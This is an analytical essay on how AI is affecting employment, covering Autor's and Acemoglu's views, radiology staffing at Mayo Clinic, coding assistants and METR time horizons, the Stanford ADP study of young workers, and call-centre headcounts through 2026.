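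The role of unions is harder to settle. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that neither the decline of unions nor companies' growing market power had a major effect on wage inequality, which contradicts Mishel and is hard to reconcile with what Autor told Lohr in 2020. But Acemoglu told Dizikes that labour's bargaining power influences the pace of automation. If weaker unions made it easier for firms to automate, some of the damage the study attributes to automation began with the unions' decline. Acemoglu called the findings "controversial" because they imply that automation had a much bigger effect than anyone else had found.

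### Autor's case for AI

In *How One Tech Skeptic Decided A.I. Might Benefit the Middle Class* (April 2024), Lohr returned to Autor, who had spent decades documenting the harm that technology and trade did to workers. An influential 2003 study that Autor co-wrote attributed to computers 60 percent of the shift in demand towards college graduates over three decades. Lohr wrote that Autor's new position looked like "a stunning conversion", and Autor said the facts had changed.

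His argument rests on a difference between conventional software and generative AI. Conventional software follows rules written by a programmer, so it could take over work like payroll, where someone could write down every step. People without four-year degrees held most of the office and factory jobs full of such steps, and they lost out. Nobody can write down every step of diagnosing a patient, so that kind of judgment stayed with expensive experts. Generative AI learns from "lots and lots of examples" instead of rules, so it can help with judgment too.

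Autor thinks this could let people with less training do some of the work of doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors. An AI assistant might suggest a diagnosis that a health worker hadn't considered, or warn against prescribing two drugs together. Workers who take on these more valuable tasks should earn more, including some without degrees. For this to happen, AI has to help people exercise judgment without replacing them, and customers have to buy much more expert work as it gets cheaper. Autor doubted that AI could replace human judgment entirely, and he considered the demand for health care, education, software and legal advice almost limitless, but he told Lohr that his overall case was "not a forecast but an argument".

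Lohr's main evidence that it could work was an experiment, published in *Science* in 2023, by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, two MIT graduate students whom Autor advised. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals and gave them short writing tasks from their own fields, such as press releases and brief reports. Everyone did one task unaided, and a random half got access to ChatGPT before the second. Experienced people from the same occupations then graded the work. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 percent and raised the average quality by 18 percent, and the people who had done worst on the first task gained the most.

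This is good evidence that AI can narrow gaps in performance on short, self-contained tasks, but much weaker evidence for Autor's larger claim. All the participants had been to college, so the experiment didn't test whether people without degrees can do expert work, and a poor press release does less harm than a wrong diagnosis. Lohr himself added that bigger productivity gains for less experienced workers don't guarantee them better pay or careers, which also depend on employers, bargaining power and policy.

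Lohr also quoted two sceptics. Laura Tyson, a Berkeley economist who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, called Autor's hypothesis "only one possible scenario" and said that the effect on wages and jobs was very uncertain. Acemoglu said of the hope that technology would lift everyone, "We've been here before with other digital technologies, and it hasn't happened." Autor can answer that AI, unlike those technologies, doesn't follow rules, but that answers only part of the objection, since an employer who can save money by replacing a worker has the same reason to do it with either kind of software.

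### Where the economists stand in 2026

Autor has since refined his argument, making it less comforting. In *Expertise* (2025), he and Neil Thompson, also of MIT, argue that automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks it removes. If it removes the easy tasks, the rest of the job requires more expertise, so pay rises but fewer people qualify. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job and its pay falls. They found both patterns in four decades of US data.

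The second pattern resembles what Autor hoped for in 2024. Suppose AI lets many more people do a job that pays $50 an hour, and the pay falls to $35. Someone who used to earn $20 elsewhere is much better off, but everyone who already had the job is worse off. Taxi driving became easier to enter in this way, and the share of US adults working as drivers nearly tripled after Uber and Lyft arrived, according to the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future.

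Autor and Acemoglu are closer on policy than their exchange in Lohr's article suggests. Since 2023 they and their MIT colleague Simon Johnson have argued together for "pro-worker AI", meaning AI that extends what workers can do instead of replacing them. They want more equal taxes on labour and equipment, and public money for research on such AI. Autor told Lohr in 2024 that how people use the technology "is up to us", and in 2026 Acemoglu told Dizikes that "it's all a choice". Autor and Acemoglu differ mainly over what companies are likely to choose if governments don't intervene.

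Other economists have become more worried. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026) reprints a Times article from that spring without a byline, so it may not be Lohr's. It reports that most economists still saw little evidence of AI disrupting the job market but had begun to take the possibility seriously. In a survey, most economists expected slightly faster growth and no major change from the past. They thought rapid progress in AI was unlikely but plausible, and that if it happened, it would increase inequality and eliminate millions of jobs.

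One of the examples is a problem for Autor's argument. Molly Kinder, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, found that she no longer needed anyone for the basic research she used to give to students and recent graduates. AI helped the weaker writers most in Noy and Zhang's experiment, but in Kinder's case it did the beginners' work instead of helping them do it. Which outcome becomes more common depends partly on how much a novice can add to the software's output, and that amount has probably shrunk since 2023.

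Daniel Rock and Erik Brynjolfsson, two of the economists in the article, had worked on the task force's paper about the productivity paradox. The task force's final report in 2020 described delays, "often on the scale of decades", between an invention and its effects on workers. Rock told the Times that he didn't think AI had hit the labour market yet, "but I think it's coming". Brynjolfsson agreed that such effects sometimes take decades, but said, "I don't think it's going to be decades this time."

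## Radiologists and programmers: the 2025 articles and the job figures since

In 2025 Lohr reported on two occupations that prominent technologists had expected AI to take over, radiology and programming. He concluded both times that AI was changing the job without ending it. David Autor appears in both articles and says in one that predictions of job losses often "underestimate the complexity of the work that people actually do".

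### Hinton's forecast and the Mayo Clinic

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" and that it was "completely obvious" AI would outperform them within five years. Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, reported from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, where the radiology staff had grown 55 percent since the forecast, to more than 400. Lohr wrote that Hinton was broadly right about the technology's impact, "just not as a job killer".

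In 2016, Mayo's radiologists took the forecast seriously enough to set up a group to study AI. By 2025 the department had an AI team of 40 people. One of its tools measures the volume of a patient's kidneys, which can help predict declining kidney function before blood tests show it. Theodora Potretzke, a radiologist who helped design the tool, used to measure the volume largely by hand, with an on-screen ruler and some guesswork. Now she clicks an icon, which saves her 15 to 30 minutes per image. She told Lohr she was comfortable handing over the measurement but not the interpretation.

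Radiologists also advise surgeons and other doctors, talk to patients, write reports and study medical records. Lohr uses these duties to explain why the forecast failed. They explain the past decade well but may protect radiologists less in the next one. AI tools already help to draft reports, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, and language models summarise long records well.

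Hinton told Lohr by email that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected that within a few years a radiologist and AI together would interpret most medical images. This clarification does more to support his technical claim than his advice to stop training radiologists, which makes sense only if analysing images is nearly the whole job. The longer version of Hinton's remarks in Chicago Booth Review includes a hedge that Lohr leaves out, "It might be 10 years", but ten years later radiologists are in short supply.

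### What one hospital can show

Mayo is good evidence that a hospital can use AI heavily and still employ more radiologists. It is much weaker evidence about hospitals in general, few of which could afford a 40-person AI team. Mayo's radiology staff grew by about 5 percent a year, while the American College of Radiology expects the whole specialty to grow by 26 percent over 30 years, which is less than 1 percent a year. Stempniak, in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, describes the College's figure as a forecast of supply, so it doesn't estimate how many radiologists hospitals will want to hire.

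We also can't tell from the staff figures how many radiologists Mayo would have hired without AI. The staff grew 55 percent to 400, so it started at about 260. Suppose the department's workload doubled over those nine years. Without AI it would have needed about 520 radiologists, so the software would have done the work of 120 people whom Mayo never hired. Alternatively, AI may have made scans more useful and led doctors to order more of them, in which case some of the 140 new jobs exist because of AI, and the headcount is still 400. The number of scans per radiologist and a comparison with similar hospitals that adopted AI later would help distinguish the two cases, but Lohr gives neither.

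### Radiology in 2026

The shortage is better evidence for Lohr's view than Mayo's headcount, because it covers the whole field. Some US hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month, partly because an ageing population needs more scans. The physician Robert Wachter writes in *Premature Autopsy* that the scare put medical students off radiology, and that graduates of US medical schools filled only 41 percent of the country's radiology training places in 2020. By 2024 the number of US students choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled. Hinton's forecast may have contributed to the shortage that is now evidence against it, though graduates of foreign schools may have taken many of the places that Americans avoided.

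Most tools on sale detect only one condition. Wachter describes a demonstration in which software found a fracture in one bone of the forearm but missed another an inch away, in a bone it hadn't been trained on. A scan of a patient with unexplained weight loss could reveal any of several hundred diseases. Under the US regulator's current process, a company needs separate approval for each condition its software detects, which takes many months and can cost more than $1 million. A more general model could overcome the technical limit, but it would still need regulatory approval.

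Whether a hospital needs the radiologist depends on more than accuracy. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* gives a hypothetical example from Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, in which AI finds 95 percent of lung nodules and radiologists find 90 percent. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would miss 0.5 percent. But the radiologist has to know when to overrule the software, and in one study even experienced radiologists became much less accurate at reading mammograms when the AI gave them a wrong answer.

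The best evidence that AI could reduce the need for radiologists comes from a Swedish trial that Wachter describes. It randomly assigned about 80,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI checked the scan first. If the AI found nothing suspicious, one radiologist signed off. Screening with AI detected 20 percent more cancers and cut radiologists' work by 44 percent, so screening would have to grow by 79 percent to keep the same radiologists busy. But most of the reduction came from dropping the second reader, so AI would reduce the work much less at a hospital that already uses one radiologist per scan.

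Wachter suspects that medicine will eventually need fewer radiologists, or the same number to read far more scans, but that the change will take several decades. If so, Hinton will have been right about its direction, but that is little help to students who have to choose a specialty now.

### Coding assistants in early 2025

Three months before the radiology article, Lohr wrote about programmers in *A.I. Is Prompting an Evolution, Not Extinction, for Coders*, which The Star (2025) reprinted under almost the same headline. His main example was John Giorgi, a computer scientist at a health care start-up, whose AI assistant finished lines of code, suggested changes, found bugs and ran basic tests. The assistant made mistakes but saved him up to an hour on many days.

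Lohr reported that studies in real businesses found such tools raised developers' daily productivity by 10 to 30 percent. In a company survey, developers at the consulting firm KPMG said they saved an average of 4.5 hours a week, about 11 percent of a 40-hour week, though people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the tools of early 2025 slowed experienced developers by 19 percent. The early gains were therefore less certain than Lohr's range suggests.

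Lohr expected demand for developers to keep growing. He wrote, without citing a source, that better tools had automated some coding tasks for decades while demand for software and the people who make it had "only increased". He had also argued from past false alarms when he wrote about lawyers. The record for developers was already less clear than he implied. ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP, had found that the US employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier.

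His sources were also more cautious than the headline. Arnal Dayaratna, an analyst at the research firm IDC, said AI wouldn't eliminate the need for developers, then added, "Not anytime soon anyway." Autor expected AI to affect developers deeply, and sooner than other occupations. Thomas Dohmke, who ran GitHub, a Microsoft-owned coding site that sold an AI assistant, predicted that AI would soon write 80 to 90 percent of companies' code, with developers directing it.

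Lohr reported weak demand for developers with three years' experience or less, a problem that later data made more prominent. Analysts told him it was too early to say how much of the weakness was due to AI. Giorgi gave his assistant some tasks that he might otherwise have given an intern, and said he would be worried if he were entering the field now.

### From assistants to agents

By late 2026 developers could hand an agent a whole task, whereas Giorgi's assistant mostly helped while he did the work himself. METR tracks progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time. Task length here means how long the work takes a skilled human. The time horizon had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace it would have grown nearly 40-fold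 in the 21 months after Lohr's article. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are still improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure.

A time horizon of a full working day wouldn't mean that a model could replace an employee for a day. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are closer to those of a new hire or contractor than to those of someone who knows the project, and most of the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A company may also need a model to succeed much more often than half the time.

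The models are weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for METR, and the staff judged none of them useful. This supports Lohr's point that engineers do far more than write code, but AI can now do more of the job. Agents now do a good deal of troubleshooting, which he listed among engineers' other duties. Spotify's description of its developers' work is close to what Dohmke predicted. The company says most of them no longer need to write code and only review what AI has written, as Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) note in *Rethinking Automation Risk*.

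### The Stanford payroll study

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues, who use payroll records from ADP. They follow a fixed set of firms so that companies joining or leaving ADP don't distort the trend. The sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They match each job title to an occupation and sort the occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Their main results use the exposure ratings from the OpenAI and University of Pennsylvania study that Lohr cited in 2023. They then compare how employment has changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, by exposure group and age.

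Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a 16 percent relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, using data up to September 2025. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. The estimate compares occupations within the same firm, which excludes the effect of hiring cuts that affect exposed and unexposed jobs alike. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, while it kept growing for older developers.

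The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) leads with a simpler calculation. It reports that by June 2026 young workers' employment had fallen about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grown about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers who had exposed jobs in 2022, there were now 89. If those jobs had kept pace with the others, there would have been 110, so the shortfall is 21/110, or 19 percent. About half of the shortfall is growth that did not happen. The 16 and 19 percent figures don't show a trend, because the methods differ. By the simpler method, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has widened by four points in about a year.

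The gap comes from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed occupations haven't become more likely to leave or lose their jobs. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them instead of working through the tasks with it. This is the pattern one would expect if AI were doing beginners' work, but several findings make the cause uncertain:

- **The 16 percent estimate has become less reliable.** The researchers improved the way they match jobs to occupations, and the within-firm estimates turned out to be sensitive to such choices, as they acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). The results still point in the same direction.
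- **Education accounts for much of the gap.** Between the most and least exposed groups, the gap is 18 percentage points. It shrinks to 9 once the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. In another version of the sample it shrinks to 6, too small to distinguish from chance. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, this adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. If the pandemic left graduates less prepared for work, the adjustment is right.
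- **Some of the fall began before ChatGPT.** Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained 13 points on those in the least exposed early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The first 13 of those only undid the boom, which leaves 17 to explain.
- **National survey data show a much smaller gap.** Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, compared with 13 in the ADP data.

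The last objection matters less for the jobs Lohr writes about. In professional, information and financial services, the figures from the two sources are close, at 21 and 23 points. In the ADP data, rising interest rates explain almost none of the gap and remote work explains little of it, although other researchers, using online profiles and job adverts, found that remote work accounted for much of the pattern. The weakness in young people's office employment therefore looks real, but how much of it AI caused is still unknown.

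This fits what Lohr reported about junior developers but is hard to reconcile with his headline. "Evolution" describes the experience of a 40-year-old developer whose tools have changed, but not that of a graduate who can't get a first job.

### Total employment and call centres

Overall employment fits his expectation much better. Total employment in the ADP sample grew about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew about 4 percent. In EconoFact's interview *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (July 2026), the economist Jed Kolko said that most careful research had found no meaningful difference between workers more and less affected by AI.

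Both findings can be true because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. In 2022, 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups. A shortfall of 21 jobs per 100 among those young workers is therefore at most 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample, spread over three and a half years, and ordinary growth easily offsets a loss of that size in the total.

Broady and colleagues also found that jobs and wages grew between 2019 and 2024 in occupations where AI is most applicable. This is weaker support for Lohr than it seems, because more than half of that period was before ChatGPT and all of it was before agents were common. They also point to a kind of job loss that his articles on individual occupations don't cover: a company can cut jobs to pay for AI even if AI can't do those jobs. In March 2026 the software company Oracle began layoffs that could affect 20,000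 to 30,000 of its 162,000 employees while it spent more on AI data centres.

Call centre work is the clearest case of an occupation that has begun to shrink. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, puts worldwide headcount 5.3 percent below its peak of December 2023. Headcount has been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, the first such declines since the data began in 2009. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though the timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused it.

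The Philippines is an exception so far. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that its contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of 3.7 percent. AI may be helping them win foreign work. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when software reduces language barriers. But an industry can grow and still hire fewer people than it would have without AI, as at Mayo.

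A fall of 5.3 percent in nearly three years is closer to Lohr's rising tide than to a sudden wave, but it fits less well with his hope that workers will move into better jobs as AI takes over routine tasks. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8 percent of the call-centre workers who moved to other work reached technical support, software and similar roles, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.
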